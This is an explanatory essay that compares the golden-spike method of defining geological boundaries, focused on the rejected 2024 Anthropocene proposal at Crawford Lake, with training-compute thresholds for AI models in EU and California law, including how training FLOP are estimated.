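# The Anthropocene boundary and AI compute thresholds: can a single marker stand for an uneven change?

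## What is a golden spike, and what is a compute threshold?

A golden spike is a point in a body of rock or ice that defines the start of a unit of geological time for the whole world. Its formal name is Global Boundary Stratotype Section and Point (GSSP). The nickname comes from the metal pin, usually bronze, that geologists often drive into the rock at the chosen level. A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations set in law. If training an AI model takes more operations than that, the model or its developer comes under extra duties.

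A golden spike and a compute threshold each use a single marker for a change that happens unevenly. In *Unprecedented planetary change in a human lifetime?*, Turner and Waters give the example of early industrialisation, which reached different parts of the world at different times, so no single level in the world's sediments marks it. AI models may likewise gain different abilities at different amounts of training, with any harm coming later still. Can one marker stand for a change like that? Geologists debated a version of this question in 2024, when they voted down a golden spike for the Anthropocene, a proposed epoch of overwhelming human influence on the planet. Lawmakers in Europe and California have written compute thresholds into law. Comparing the two markers requires drawing on separate literatures in stratigraphy (the study of rock layers) and AI governance.

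### Layers, and the problem of matching them

Sediment settles on top of older sediment, so in an undisturbed sequence each layer is younger than the one under it. Geologists call this the law of superposition. The International Commission on Stratigraphy (ICS), which keeps the official geological time scale, uses it in its *Stratigraphic Guide* as the check on every other method of determining which of two layers is older. Superposition shows the order of layers within one cliff, but not whether a layer in that cliff is the same age as a layer on another continent. Geologists need correlation for that, which means identifying layers in different places as the same age.

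Geologists match rock layers mostly by what is in them. Fossils are the classic tool because an extinct species does not return. Some volcanic ash contains minerals whose radioactive decay gives an age in years. The Earth's magnetic field has flipped many times, and sediments can preserve the direction it had when they formed. All of these methods have limits. One magnetic flip looks much like another, so a geologist needs a fossil or a radioactive date to know which flip is in the rock. Animals lived only where conditions suited them, so their fossils are not found everywhere. The type of rock is a poor guide over any distance. When the sea slowly floods a coast, beach sand forms further and further inland, so one continuous bed of sand is younger at its landward end. Such a bed is diachronous, meaning that its age differs from place to place.

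Nineteenth-century geologists tried to get round this by naming each unit after a model outcrop. In *Golden spikes, scientific types, and the ma(r)king of deep time*, the philosopher of science Witteveen (2024) describes the problems that followed. The French geologist Alcide d'Orbigny divided the Jurassic into ten stages, the smallest units in worldwide use, and he believed these were natural divisions that held across the whole Earth. Geologists in other countries could not find his divisions in their own rocks, so they named new stages to fit what they did find. By the 1930s there were nearly 130 names for overlapping pieces of the Jurassic. Many of the model outcrops also stopped at a break in the record, so rock that formed elsewhere during the missing time belonged to no unit.

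The golden spike solved this problem by defining only the bottom of a unit. The unit's top is wherever the next unit begins, so units cannot have gaps between them or overlap. If a spike later turns out to sit on a break in the rock record, the missing time belongs to the older unit.

### The point and its markers

A golden spike has two physical parts, a section and a point. The section is exposed rock, or a core of ice or some other deposit, that built up without interruption. The point is one level within that section. The International Commission on Stratigraphy's *Global Boundary Stratotype Section and Points* gives fairly precise positions for these levels. The Holocene, the current epoch, begins 1,492.45 metres down an ice core from Greenland. The Holocene's latest subdivision begins 7.45 millimetres into a mineral deposit from a cave in north-east India. The Cenozoic, the era that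 followed the dinosaurs, begins at a reddish layer near El Kef in Tunisia, at the base of half a metre of dark clay.

A level in a Tunisian hillside is useful in Argentina only if geologists can recognise it there. So each proposal also names a primary marker, the signal geologists will use to recognise the level elsewhere, and as many secondary markers as they can find near it. The primary marker is often the first appearance of a fossil species, but it can also be a chemical shift or a magnetic reversal.

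The Chibanian stage, which began about 774,000 years ago, is an example. Its spike is in a river cliff at Chiba in Japan, at the base of a thin bed of volcanic ash. The ash identifies the level at Chiba, but geologists can't use it in most other places. They can instead look for the last full reversal of the Earth's magnetic field, whose midpoint lies 1.1 metres above the spike at Chiba. The ICS has approved an auxiliary section in southern Italy for the same boundary. There, a ratio of two beryllium isotopes peaks around the time of the reversal, so a geologist can place the boundary close to the right level without the Japanese ash. That placement is still an interpretation, and an auxiliary section does not contain a second spike.

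Coe, Erba and Henderson, in *Guidelines and proforma for a GSSP/GSSA proposal to the ICS* (2025), tell proposers to describe the relation between point and marker carefully, because the primary marker fixes the point only at the chosen section. In other sections the marker may lie somewhat above or below the true level, and in some regions a secondary marker may be the better guide. They also advise proposers to think about correlation before definition, meaning that a level is worth defining only if it can be traced in other sections.

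Finney, in *The reality of GSSPs* (2013), goes further and argues that a spike is useful only if it sits among many different signals, because only then can a geologist test whether the primary marker has the same age in two places. If a fossil first appears above a certain chemical shift at the spike but below it at another site, then either the fossil or the shift differs in age between the two places. A geologist who had looked at the fossil alone would have missed this. His cautionary examples are several spikes from the Silurian period, which geologists set at the bases of zones named for graptolites, extinct colonial sea animals, in sections where graptolites do not occur. Those spikes do represent moments in time, but nobody could reliably find the same moments anywhere else.

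### One age everywhere, and changes that spread

Geologists call a boundary isochronous when it has the same age everywhere. The boundary at a golden spike is isochronous by definition, because it marks the moment when the material at that point formed, and that moment was the same in Tunisia and Argentina. The International Commission on Stratigraphy adds that, in practice, boundaries are synchronous only as far as existing methods can show. Changes around the boundary can differ in age from place to place. For example, a species evolves in one place and reaches others later, or never. Its first appearance is therefore diachronous to some degree, even when geologists use it to trace an isochronous line.

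A boundary's primary marker can turn out to be at a different level from its golden spike. This happened with the earliest spike, set in the 1970s at Klonk near Prague to mark the base of the Devonian period. Aretz and Hesselbo report in *Global Stratotype Sections and Points (GSSP) and Stratotypes* (2013) that researchers later found the primary marker below the spike. The boundary stayed where it was, because the point defines it, and geologists turned to other signals to trace it. A similar discovery caused more trouble at La Serre in southern France, where a spike at the base of Bed 89 marks the base of the Carboniferous. The marker fossil was found lower down, at the base of Bed 85. The ICS register now lists that boundary as impossible to correlate with precision, and geologists have been working on a revision. The two cases suggest, in line with Finney's point, that a boundary can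 survive the failure of its primary marker if it has good secondary ones.

Geologists mostly avoid putting spikes where the rock changes most. Witteveen quotes the ICS guidelines on this point: "an obvious boundary should be suspect". When the rock or fossils in a cliff change abruptly, it is often because the layers that held the transition have eroded away or never formed. The Canadian geologist Digby McLaren wanted boundaries in places where "nothing happened".

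A spike may therefore be placed near the event that made people want a boundary, rather than at it. The base of the Triassic, about 252 million years ago, is associated with the worst mass extinction on record, but its spike, at Meishan in eastern China, marks the first appearance of *Hindeodus parvus*, a small extinct animal from the recovery after the extinction. The spike after the extinction at the end of the Triassic was placed in the same way. Aretz and Hesselbo, who describe both cases, are uneasy about how far this can go, because they think non-specialists should be able to follow the logic of a boundary and that a spike with meaning only for stratigraphers is wasted. Witteveen traces the underlying disagreement to the middle of the twentieth century, when stratigraphers argued, as they still do to some extent, over whether they were finding natural boundaries or making conventional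 ones.

### Boundaries set in years

Golden spikes need continuous and preferably fossil-rich rock, which is scarce for most of the Earth's history. Rocks from before the Cambrian period, which began about 539 million years ago, are patchy. Heat and pressure have altered many of them, and few contain fossils that indicate an age. For this older time, geologists have mostly used a Global Standard Stratigraphic Age (GSSA), or standard age, which defines a boundary by a number of years instead of a point in the rock. The best-known example is the start of the Proterozoic eon, set at 2,500 million years ago.

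Cohen, Harper and colleagues (2025) explain in *The ICS international chronostratigraphic chart this decade* that numerical age is not part of a golden spike's definition, whereas a standard age is defined by its number. The base of the Cambrian is marked by a golden spike in Newfoundland. When dating improved, its published age changed from about 541 million years to 538.8 million, but the spike stayed in the same bed. The base of the Proterozoic is a standard age, fixed at 2,500 million years. Better dating cannot change that figure, but it can show that a given rock belongs on the other side of the boundary.

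*A template for an improved rock-based subdivision of the pre-Cryogenian timescale* (Shields, Strachan and colleagues, 2022) recounts the number's history. A subcommission began work in 1966 and heard several kinds of proposals, including equal intervals of time and divisions at breaks in the rock record. Early on, it set an approximate age of 2,500 million years for a boundary that its members knew to be somewhat transitional. Geologists then chose round ages for the subdivisions of the Proterozoic, intended to bracket major episodes of mountain building and volcanic activity. The scheme became official at the start of the 1990s.

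Shields and colleagues, a group that the ICS set up to prepare a replacement, list three problems with the original scheme. Its ages are not tied to particular rocks, the mountain-building episodes they are based on happened at different times in different places, and geologists have no major chemical or biological signals for tracing the boundaries from place to place. Their strongest example is the Cryogenian period, which is named for two enormous glaciations. The original scheme ran it from 850 to 650 million years ago, but later dating put the start of the first glaciation at about 717 million years ago and the second at roughly 645 to 635 million. The scheme therefore started the period some 130 million years too early and ended it before the second glaciation had begun. Geologists have since marked the end of the period with a golden spike in South Australia and given its start a provisional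 age of about 720 million years.

A standard age can be based on measurements. In 2022 the ICS fixed the start of the Hadean, the Earth's first eon, at 4,567 million years ago, using measurements of primitive meteorites. No rock on Earth is that old, so there is nowhere to put a golden spike. But a golden spike will replace the 2,500-million-year line, according to a note in the ICS register.

### The votes

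A boundary of either kind becomes official through a series of votes set out by the International Commission on Stratigraphy (ICS). A working group usually studies the candidate sections and drafts the proposal. The proposal then goes to the subcommission for that part of the time scale, which has about 20 voting members, and needs support from more than 60% of them. The percentage is of all voting members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, and a proposal needs 13 votes in a subcommission of 20. The ICS votes next, with one vote each for its executive officers and the chairs of its 17 subcommissions, and a supermajority must again agree. Finally, the executive committee of the parent body, the International Union of Geological Sciences (IUGS), can ratify the proposal by a majority vote.

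After that, nobody may propose a change for ten years. The process is deliberately slow. Cohen and colleagues count 81 golden spikes for the 102 stages since the start of the Cambrian, with one to three added in a typical year. Geologists occasionally move a spike. After a hydroelectric dam permanently flooded one in southern China, they traced the level to an accessible site nearby and ratified a new spike there in 2023. The Anthropocene proposal got as far as the subcommission, which rejected it.

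### Counting operations

A compute threshold has no section and no pin. To see what it does have, one needs to know what the number counts.

An AI model of the kind these laws address is a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train a language model, a developer feeds it text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. The model predicts the next token, and a training program adjusts the parameters to improve the prediction slightly. The arithmetic this takes is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, whereas FLOPS, or FLOP per second, measures the speed of a chip. A slow machine running for a year can do the same number of FLOP as a fast one running for a week.

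Nobody has to count the operations one at a time. For most large language models a simple approximation does well:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in training. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, and for models that use only part of their parameters on any given token, N should include only the part in use.

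Llama 3.1 405B, a model that the American company Meta released in 2024, makes a convenient example. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The European Union sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP and California sets its at 10²⁶. The model's training compute is nearly four times the EU threshold but well below California's. By the same formula, a model of this size passes 10²⁵ FLOP after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through Meta's training run. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶.

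Lawmakers worry about what a model can do, but they count operations as a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what a rule is about. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, defends this choice. Training compute correlates with a model's capabilities and risks, a rule can state it exactly because it is a quantity, and outsiders can verify it. A developer who has settled on N and D can also work out C before training starts, when there is not yet a model to test. For these reasons, the paper judges training compute the most suitable measure at present for identifying general-purpose models that deserve a closer look, and considerably better than the alternatives.

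They are equally clear that training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, so they would use the threshold only as a first filter. For instance, a developer whose model crossed it would have to notify the regulator, and the model would undergo evaluations and a risk assessment. Those results, rather than training compute alone, would inform which safeguards are appropriate. They also expect the threshold to need updating as the technology and the market change, and want regulators to use other measures alongside it.

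## What did geologists propose for the Anthropocene, and why was it rejected?

Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist, proposed the Anthropocene in 2000 at a meeting of an international research programme on global change. He thought the Earth had left the Holocene, the fairly stable 11,700 years since the last ice age, and entered a new epoch. As Zalasiewicz, Thomas and colleagues recount in *What should the Anthropocene mean?* (2024), Crutzen first dated the change to the Industrial Revolution in late eighteenth-century Europe. Later data pointed to the mid-twentieth century, when carbon emissions and the production of plastics, metals and meat began to climb much faster, a surge researchers call the Great Acceleration.

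In 2009 the Subcommission on Quaternary Stratigraphy (SQS), the part of the ICS responsible for the last 2.6 million years, set up the Anthropocene Working Group (AWG). The group had to decide whether recent deposits held enough evidence for a new unit of geological time, and what rank that unit should have. According to IUGS's *The Anthropocene* (2024), the idea came from Philip Gibbard, a Cambridge geologist who then chaired the subcommission. He voted against the group's proposal fifteen years later. The AWG began as a small group of geoscientists and grew to more than 30 people, including geographers, archaeologists and a few lawyers. In a 2016 ballot, 34 of its 35 members agreed that the Anthropocene was real in stratigraphic terms, and 30 wanted to make it official.

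### Rival starting points

The AWG had to pick a start date before it could look for a golden spike. Zalasiewicz, Waters and colleagues compared three options in *When did the Anthropocene begin?* (2015): thousands of years ago, the Industrial Revolution around 1800, and the mid-twentieth century.

The early start had serious support, especially among archaeologists. Farmers had cleared land for millennia, and according to one hypothesis this raised atmospheric carbon dioxide from 260 to 280 parts per million, enough to hold off the next ice age. One suggested boundary was the base of a soil layer that formed across much of Europe about 2,000 years ago. Such a level was hard to trace elsewhere, because soils and artefacts are local or regional and early farming left hardly any mark on the seabed. An Anthropocene that began so early would also overlap with most of the Holocene, making it redundant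 as a unit.

Zalasiewicz and his co-authors chose the mid-twentieth century because its signal was the strongest and the closest to being the same age everywhere. They proposed defining the boundary by a standard age, the moment of the first nuclear explosion, at Alamogordo, New Mexico, on 16 July 1945. Further explosions followed on average every 9.6 days until 1988, and their fallout reached sediments worldwide. They expected that later geologists might replace the date, but thought it would serve for a generation.

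The AWG chose a golden spike, with plutonium as the primary marker, over a calendar date. A date is easy to agree on and requires no physical site, but sediment from that date may not show anything unusual. In the lake that the AWG eventually chose, plutonium did not rise sharply until 1952, seven years after the Alamogordo nuclear test.

Another candidate was a dip in atmospheric carbon dioxide around 1610. Its supporters attribute it to the mass deaths of Indigenous people after Europeans reached the Americas, which let forest grow back over abandoned farmland. Zalasiewicz and colleagues reply that the dip was brief and only about 10 parts per million, compared with a rise of about 140 over the past two centuries. They make a similar objection to traces of lead smelting from about 3,000 years ago, which survive in European peat and Greenland ice.

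Clifford, an environmental historian, suspects that the search for a golden spike steered the group towards the nuclear age, because fallout leaves a clear record. He would have mapped coal fields, railways and plantations over several centuries. The AWG's members would accept part of this. Barnosky, a long-standing member, and Hadly stress in *Love it or hate it, the Anthropocene is here to stay* that fallout supplies a line that geologists can trace but did not cause the change.

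### Crawford Lake

Between 2020 and 2023, research teams studied 12 sites on five continents, including lakes, a peat bog, coral reefs and an Antarctic ice core. The Anthropocene Working Group (2024) reported in a newsletter that Crawford Lake in Ontario led all three rounds of its voting on the sites. In the last round, Crawford Lake won 14 of 23 votes (60.9%), just enough to reach the required 60%. Sihailongwan Lake in China came second with seven.

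Crawford Lake, which fills a limestone sinkhole, covers only 2.4 hectares but is up to 24 metres deep, so its water does not mix from top to bottom. *The varved succession of Crawford Lake, Milton, Ontario, Canada* (McCarthy, Patterson and colleagues, 2023) describes how the lake's yearly layers form. In summer, when the surface water is warm and alkaline enough, calcite crystals form in the top six metres and sink, leaving a pale layer on the bottom. In autumn, dark organic matter settles over it. Each pair of pale and dark layers, called a varve, represents one year. Nothing larger than microscopic crustaceans lives on the bottom, so the layers stay undisturbed.

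The teams lowered a very cold sampler through the winter ice into the lake bed, so that the mud froze onto it with its layers intact. They dated the layers by counting from the thickest white one, which they assigned to 1935, an exceptionally hot and dry year. The lake's bottom water is unusually rich in oxygen for a lake that does not mix, which helps keep plutonium in the layer where it landed.

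The plutonium came from nuclear tests in the open air, mainly of hydrogen bombs. The United States exploded the first, Ivy Mike, on Enewetak Atoll in the Pacific in November 1952. Zalasiewicz and colleagues plot the resulting rise in plutonium at six sites, in Canada, China, Japan, Poland, California and the Baltic Sea. Hadly and Barnosky date the rise to 1952, give or take two years, which is a small spread compared with any other boundary on the time scale. The lake also has secondary markers, including fly ash from burning fossil fuels, a shift in nitrogen isotopes and a sharp fall in elm pollen as Dutch elm disease killed the trees.

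Older human traces lie deeper in the same mud. Maize pollen records Indigenous farming villages of the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, and a change in sediment colour records nineteenth-century logging. McCarthy and colleagues treat these as local effects, unlike the worldwide changes of the 1950s.

Their paper put the boundary at 1950. The AWG then took a new core, in which researchers measured plutonium year by year, and 18 of 22 members voted to move the boundary to 1952. The chosen level, between that year's summer and autumn layers, was 16.2 centimetres down. The measurements used up that core, so the members later moved the point to a second core, where the same level is 17.5 centimetres down. In the same ballot, 19 members backed a notional start for the epoch at the moment of the Ivy Mike explosion, 7:15 a.m. local time on 1 November 1952. The AWG had thus partly returned to its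 1945 idea by adding a clock time to the golden spike that defined the boundary.

The group sent its proposal to the SQS on 31 October 2023, fifteen minutes before the deadline. It proposed an Anthropocene epoch with a single age, the Crawfordian, and recommended three auxiliary sections in Japan, China and Poland.

### The vote

Jan Zalasiewicz, who had led the AWG until 2020, now chaired the SQS. He and Martin Head, a vice-chair and AWG member, stood aside from running the vote because of a possible conflict of interest. Liping Zhou, the other vice-chair, and Adele Bertini, the secretary, ran it instead. They extended the discussion from late December to the end of January, and members voted from early February to 4 March 2024.

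The next day, Zhong (2024), in *Are We in the 'Anthropocene,' the Human Age?*, reported the result in the *New York Times* as 12 against, 4 in favour and 2 abstentions. ABC 17 News' *Proposal to mark a new chapter in Earth's history rejected, scientists say* carried Gibbard's figure of a rejection "by a 66% vote", which is consistent with Zhong's count if abstentions are included, since 12 of 18 is about two-thirds. The IUGS later counted three abstentions and three members who had not voted.

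| Basis | Votes or members | Against | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes and no votes only | 16 | 75% | 25% |
| Zhong's count, with 2 abstentions | 18 | 67% | 22% |
| IUGS's count, with 3 abstentions | 19 | 63% | 21% |
| All voting members | 22 | 55% | 18% |

Gibbard's 66% is the share against the proposal, and matches 12 votes out of 18, rounded down. The International Commission on Stratigraphy's *Statues & Guidelines* (2017) require 60% of the votes delivered to be in favour, which is easier to reach than 60% of all members. The proposal had at most 25% in favour on any count, so the missing abstention does not affect the outcome.

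### The complaint and the ruling

Zalasiewicz asked the ICS to annul the vote. In his report to the subcommission, reproduced in Common Dreams' *Scientific Leaders* (2024), he argued mainly that most of the voters were ineligible. The statutes limit members to 12 years, made up of a four-year term and at most two extensions. By his count, 11 of the 16 voters had served longer than that, and the remaining five were too few for the required 60% quorum.

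The statutes do contain both rules, but they do not specify what happens to a ballot from a member who has stayed too long. If the ICS had thrown out those ballots, the proposal still would not have passed. The subcommission would have had no valid decision, and the statutes call for a second round of voting in that case. Zalasiewicz wanted that round to wait until the subcommission had enough eligible members.

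He also argued that the officers had split two against two over whether to hold the vote, and that the chair's view should then have prevailed. This argument is weaker because, although the statutes make the chair the leader of a subcommission, they put the secretary in charge of organising votes and give the chair no casting vote.

Zalasiewicz also complained that the process was unfair. He wrote that the AWG could not revise its proposal after the discussion, and that the ICS told members to disregard the parts about auxiliary sections. In January, the IUGS's Geoethics Commission had sent the union's president a report on how officials had treated the group. By Zalasiewicz's account, the commission found conflicts of interest and unreasonable demands and recommended urgently halting any voting, although it did not examine whether a vote would be valid. He received the report only on 5 March,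 after the result was out. Colin Waters, who chaired the AWG by then, wrote in its newsletter that the group had learned of its defeat from the *New York Times*.

The IUGS disagreed, saying that the ICS had been pressing for a proposal since 2018, that geologists had known the details for years, and that the SQS members thought the evidence clear enough without further samples. It also said that Zhou and Bertini had followed the rules and acted "with complete integrity". Of the 17 subcommission chairs, 15 voted to back the result, one abstained, and one had a conflict of interest. The IUGS did not address the most specific complaint, about the 12-year limit, in this account.

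On 20 March 2024, the IUGS approved the vote on behalf of its president, its secretary general and the ICS (IUGS, 2024). Stanley Finney, the secretary general, had argued a decade before the dispute that a spike needs many signals around it, and had co-written papers with Gibbard and Walker that treat the Anthropocene as an event. Climate & Capitalism's *IUGS Statement* (2024) reported that the ruling allowed no appeal and that Zalasiewicz was resigning as chair.

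The ruling only kept the Anthropocene off the official time scale. The union expected scientists, politicians and the public to go on using the word, which it called "an invaluable descriptor of human impact on the Earth system", and its longer statement recommends informal use. People can therefore write about the Anthropocene without agreeing on when it began.

### Why members voted no

Members could vote yes, no or abstain, so the vote count does not show their reasons. The IUGS statement reports that many members' comments during the discussion showed they were unconvinced, but it quotes none of them. It does list three objections: human impact began much earlier, the unit would be very short, and the effects began at different times in different places. But it attributes these to the proposal's critics in general, so they may not be why the twelve who voted no did so. Individual voters'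 comments to reporters are better evidence, but the main press accounts feature only three of those who voted no: Gibbard, Mike Walker and Jan Piotrowski.

The best-documented reason, and the main one all three gave, is that human impact began long before the proposed boundary. Walker, of the University of Wales, told Zhong that this impact "goes much deeper into geological time". Piotrowski, of Aarhus University, asked about the onset of agriculture, the Industrial Revolution and the colonising of the Americas and Australia. In Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Reject Proposal to Define the Anthropocene*, Gibbard objected that the proposal made the changes seem to appear suddenly within his own lifetime, although people had been altering nature for 40,000 years.

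The AWG never disputed the early impacts. It argues that the Anthropocene was meant to mark when human activity overwhelmed the workings of the planet, and that earlier changes, however important, had not done so. Some critics also doubted that the change began at the same time everywhere, which is a separate objection and harder to answer.

The second reason was that the proposed epoch was too short. It was 71 years old when the AWG submitted it, less than 1% of the length of the Holocene, which is by far the shortest epoch. Zhong reports that several members found the definition too recent, but does not name them. On the related question of rank, Gibbard told Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, that an epoch such as the Miocene has a whole series of characteristics, whereas the Anthropocene had a single set of radioactive markers. He doubted that the ICS would have approved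 the proposal even if his subcommission had. Eos also quoted two Brazilian geologists, without describing either as a voter. Fernanda Quaglio called eighty years "a drop in the ocean", and Renato de Almeida said the Holocene could not have ended because its animals and plants are still here.

The AWG has answered this more than once. Sidik (2025), in *Anthropocene deserves official recognition, some experts maintain*, summarises the latest answer, from McCarthy, Head, Waters and Zalasiewicz. They argue that the Anthropocene's length does not matter because the Earth already works differently, and that the changes will last, some permanently. Gibbard objected to a single set of markers, but plutonium was only the primary one. In *Part 1* of the proposal, Waters, Turner and colleagues base the case for an epoch on many signals that appear or change sharply around the 1950s.

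That deals with the number of markers better than with the length of time. The statutes set no minimum length for an epoch, so the objection about length rests on a comparison with the rest of the time scale. But the AWG's reply depends partly on what will happen next, and Gibbard told Eos that geologists deal "just" with the past. An earlier critic had suggested waiting until the episode was further along before judging it. Zalasiewicz and his co-authors replied in 2015 that much larger changes might lie ahead, perhaps large enough for a new period or era, but that scientists needed a workable definition in the meantime. This will not persuade readers who think the time scale should record only what has already happened.

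The evidence that thin deposits mattered to voters is weaker. *The Anthropocene is dead. Long live the Anthropocene* (Voosen, 2024) reports that some unnamed opponents thought the marker, "some 10 centimeters of mud", was not definitive enough. Erle Ellis, an ecologist, named the boundary's recent date and shallow depth as the main reason for the rejection, but he had no vote. He had served on the AWG from 2009 until 2023. In The Conversation's *The Anthropocene is not an epoch*, he explains that he resigned because he thought the group's definition was so narrow that it would damage public understanding. The IUGS's list of objections does not include thinness.

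The mud at Crawford Lake is thin because it builds up slowly, at roughly two and a half millimetres a year (17.5 centimetres in about 71 years). Deposits of the same age are much thicker elsewhere. Zalasiewicz and colleagues argued in 2015 that people now deliberately move about 57 billion tonnes of material a year, nearly three times what rivers carry to the sea, and that the resulting deposits are substantial and distinctive. They admitted that the deposits are unusually complicated in shape and age. To place a golden spike, geologists need only a level they can find and trace, so thinness at the chosen site is no great obstacle to the boundary. It is a stronger objection to the idea that enough rock lies above the boundary to represent an epoch.

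Finally, some voters preferred to call the Anthropocene an event. Geologists use the word for changes such as the rise of oxygen in the atmosphere, which may take a long time, occur at different times in different places, and need no official start date. Zhong reports that Walker and Piotrowski hold this view, and Gibbard has argued for it in print. Head replied in Eos that their version is not strictly geological because it mixes in social criteria, and that it would always be open to reinterpretation.

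Some supporters of the proposal questioned the motives for rejecting it. Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science who co-wrote the 2015 paper, told Johnson (2024), in *Scientific Leaders*, that the irregularities strongly suggested the decision was not made on scientific grounds. Hadly and Barnosky wonder whether geologists trained to think in millions of years could not accept an epoch that began in their own lifetimes. They also point to the profession's ties with mining and energy companies. None of this is evidence about how any particular member voted, and the three who explained themselves gave reasons that geologists had debated for years. Finney, by contrast, said the proposal would have failed ten years earlier if the AWG had not avoided putting it before other stratigraphers, according to a report excerpted in Slashdot's *Are We in the 'Anthropocene,' the Human Age?*

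### After the ruling

The AWG was officially dissolved after the SQS vote, because the statutes end a working group when its task is complete. Its members carried on informally and recruited others, including Hadly. Both sides have kept publishing. The International Commission on Stratigraphy's *Annual Report 2024* (2024) lists a *Nature* piece by Maslin, Edgeworth, Ellis and Gibbard defending the rejection, and a paper in which Walker and others, including Finney, argue that the Anthropocene is best understood as an ongoing event. On the other side, Zalasiewicz and colleagues proposed in August 2024 that people in every discipline should treat the mid-twentieth century as a "quasi-formal" boundary, regardless of the official chart. In *Would Adding the Anthropocene to the Geologic Time Scale Matter?* (2025), McCarthy, Head and colleagues again argued for a formal epoch. In July 2025, AGU's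 *Commentaries and the importance of the Anthropocene* (2025) noted that another commentary had appeared in the society's journals that month.

Sources disagree about when the proposal could formally return. Voosen reports a compulsory ten-year wait, which would last until 2034, and describes it as a long-standing ICS measure to let arguments cool. McCarthy and her co-authors dispute that the question is closed until then, and the 2017 statutes contain no waiting period after a rejection. The ICS's voting procedure does describe a ten-year rule, but that rule protects boundaries the IUGS has ratified, and the IUGS has not ratified an Anthropocene boundary.

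Whether or not a waiting period applies, a new proposal would have to go through the whole process again, beginning with the same subcommission. Bertini now chairs the subcommission, and Zhou is vice-chair. Their work plan for 2024 to 2028 covers several boundaries within the Pleistocene, the epoch before the Holocene, but does not include the Anthropocene.

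## Does an uneven onset rule out a single dated marker?

The three voters who explained why they rejected the Anthropocene proposal all said that people had been changing the planet long before 1952. Some critics add that the changes came at different times in different places. If so, any single date will be too late for some regions and too early for others, and perhaps geologists should not choose one.

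### Evidence for a staggered start

Edgeworth, Richter and colleagues (2015), in *Diachronous beginnings of the Anthropocene*, examined the surface where human-altered ground meets the natural deposits underneath, which runs beneath a large share of the world's ice-free land. In some places this surface is distinct, with artefacts and the remains of buildings above it and few or none below. In others, natural processes have mixed the two layers, making the surface hard to see.

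The surface varies in age from place to place. Under the oldest streets of London it dates from Roman times, while under a new housing estate it is only as old as the foundations. Edgeworth and his co-authors stress that it is still forming, and they ask whether the Anthropocene began in the same staggered way. Colin Waters, one of the co-authors, later chaired the AWG, so both camps probably agreed on the facts about the ground.

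William Ruddiman, a climate scientist, sees signs of early farming in the air trapped in ice cores. Carbon dioxide began to rise about 8,000 years ago and eventually rose by 20 to 25 parts per million, whereas it had tended to fall at the same stage of earlier warm periods. Ruddiman attributes the difference to farmers clearing forest. He thinks a rise in methane that began about 5,000 years ago came from flooded rice fields, which were full of weeds and emitted a lot of gas while feeding relatively few people.

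Ruddiman's critics answer that only a few million people were alive at the time. That might have been enough if each farmer cleared a lot of land, and Ruddiman and Erle Ellis have estimated early clearance from both population and land use per person, but the hypothesis remains unproven. Even if it is right, it doesn't offer an obvious level for a boundary, because a rise of 25 parts per million over nearly 8,000 years is only about 0.3 parts per million per century. The signal is slow rather than uneven, since air mixes around the world within a year or two and a change in it reaches every ice core at about the same time.

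Soils record early farming more directly. Between about 550 BC and AD 950, people in the Amazon made dark, fertile earth by adding charcoal, manure and animal bones to poor ground. In the Low Countries and elsewhere, farmers spread peat and soiled animal bedding over sandy fields from about 3,000 years ago until the eighteenth century, building up layers more than half a metre thick. Farmers in north-west Italy began flooding fields for rice in the fifteenth century, and the soil there still has a grey upper layer and a mottled one beneath it.

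Some soil scientists have proposed soils like these as golden spikes for an Anthropocene that began about 2,000 years ago, when Rome, China and other large states were reshaping their land. They accepted a single date but wanted an earlier one. But their own examples make that difficult, because the soils began forming at times more than two thousand years apart. A geologist who found one could not tell from the soil alone whether it lay above or below the 2,000-year level.

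### The Anthropocene as an event

In 2021, Philip Gibbard and ten co-authors, including Bauer, Ruddiman, Edgeworth, Ellis, Mike Walker and Stanley Finney, proposed keeping the word "Anthropocene" without giving it a start date. Their paper, *A practical solution*, defines the Anthropocene as a geological event and argues that a precise global start would "drastically reduce" the term's usefulness outside geology.

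Their next paper, *The Anthropocene as an event, not an epoch* (2022), relies more heavily on diachrony. Gibbard, Walker and their colleagues object that an epoch with a fixed base fails to account for human impacts that began at different times. They write that an event can include variation in space and time, and social processes as well as environmental ones. An event does not need an exact start date. Similarly, a law can increase its duties gradually instead of imposing them all at a single threshold.

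As precedents for the proposal, Gibbard and his co-authors cite the rise of oxygen (the Great Oxidation Event), a great diversification of sea life in the Ordovician period, and the spread of plants onto land. Edgeworth, Gibbard and colleagues later sorted the physical evidence for a human event into four broad categories in *The stratigraphic basis of the Anthropocene Event* (2023), to show that the event had a basis in the geological layers.

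AWG members replied that these precedents are not events in the usual sense. Waters, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Epochs, events and episodes*, start from a standard stratigraphic guide, in which an event is "a happening, not an interval". They then divide the things that geologists call events into three groups:

| Speed and reach | Lasting change to how the planet works? | Examples | Their preferred name |
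|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and global | Yes | The asteroid impact 66 million years ago | Event |
| Fast, local to global | No | The last magnetic reversal; cooling about 8,200 years ago | Event |
| Slow, global and staggered | Sometimes | The rise of oxygen; the spread of land plants | Episode |

The rise of oxygen took more than 300 million years, and for nearly 200 million of those years oxygen repeatedly appeared and disappeared before it became permanent. Waters and his co-authors would call this an episode, and they name the long history of human impact the Anthropogenic Modification Episode. It includes the loss of about half the world's species of large land mammals and other big animals, which began in Australia about 50,000 years ago and mostly followed people from one region to the next.

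Within that long episode, Waters and his co-authors identify a cluster of much shorter signals from around 1950, including plutonium, fly ash, new organic chemicals and shifts in carbon and nitrogen isotopes. They consider the epoch and the episode compatible, because the cluster would mark the base of the epoch and the episode would cover everything people did before and after that point. Head, Zalasiewicz and colleagues (2022), in *The proposed Anthropocene Epoch/Series is underpinned by an extensive array*, also base the case for an epoch on the number of mid-century signals.

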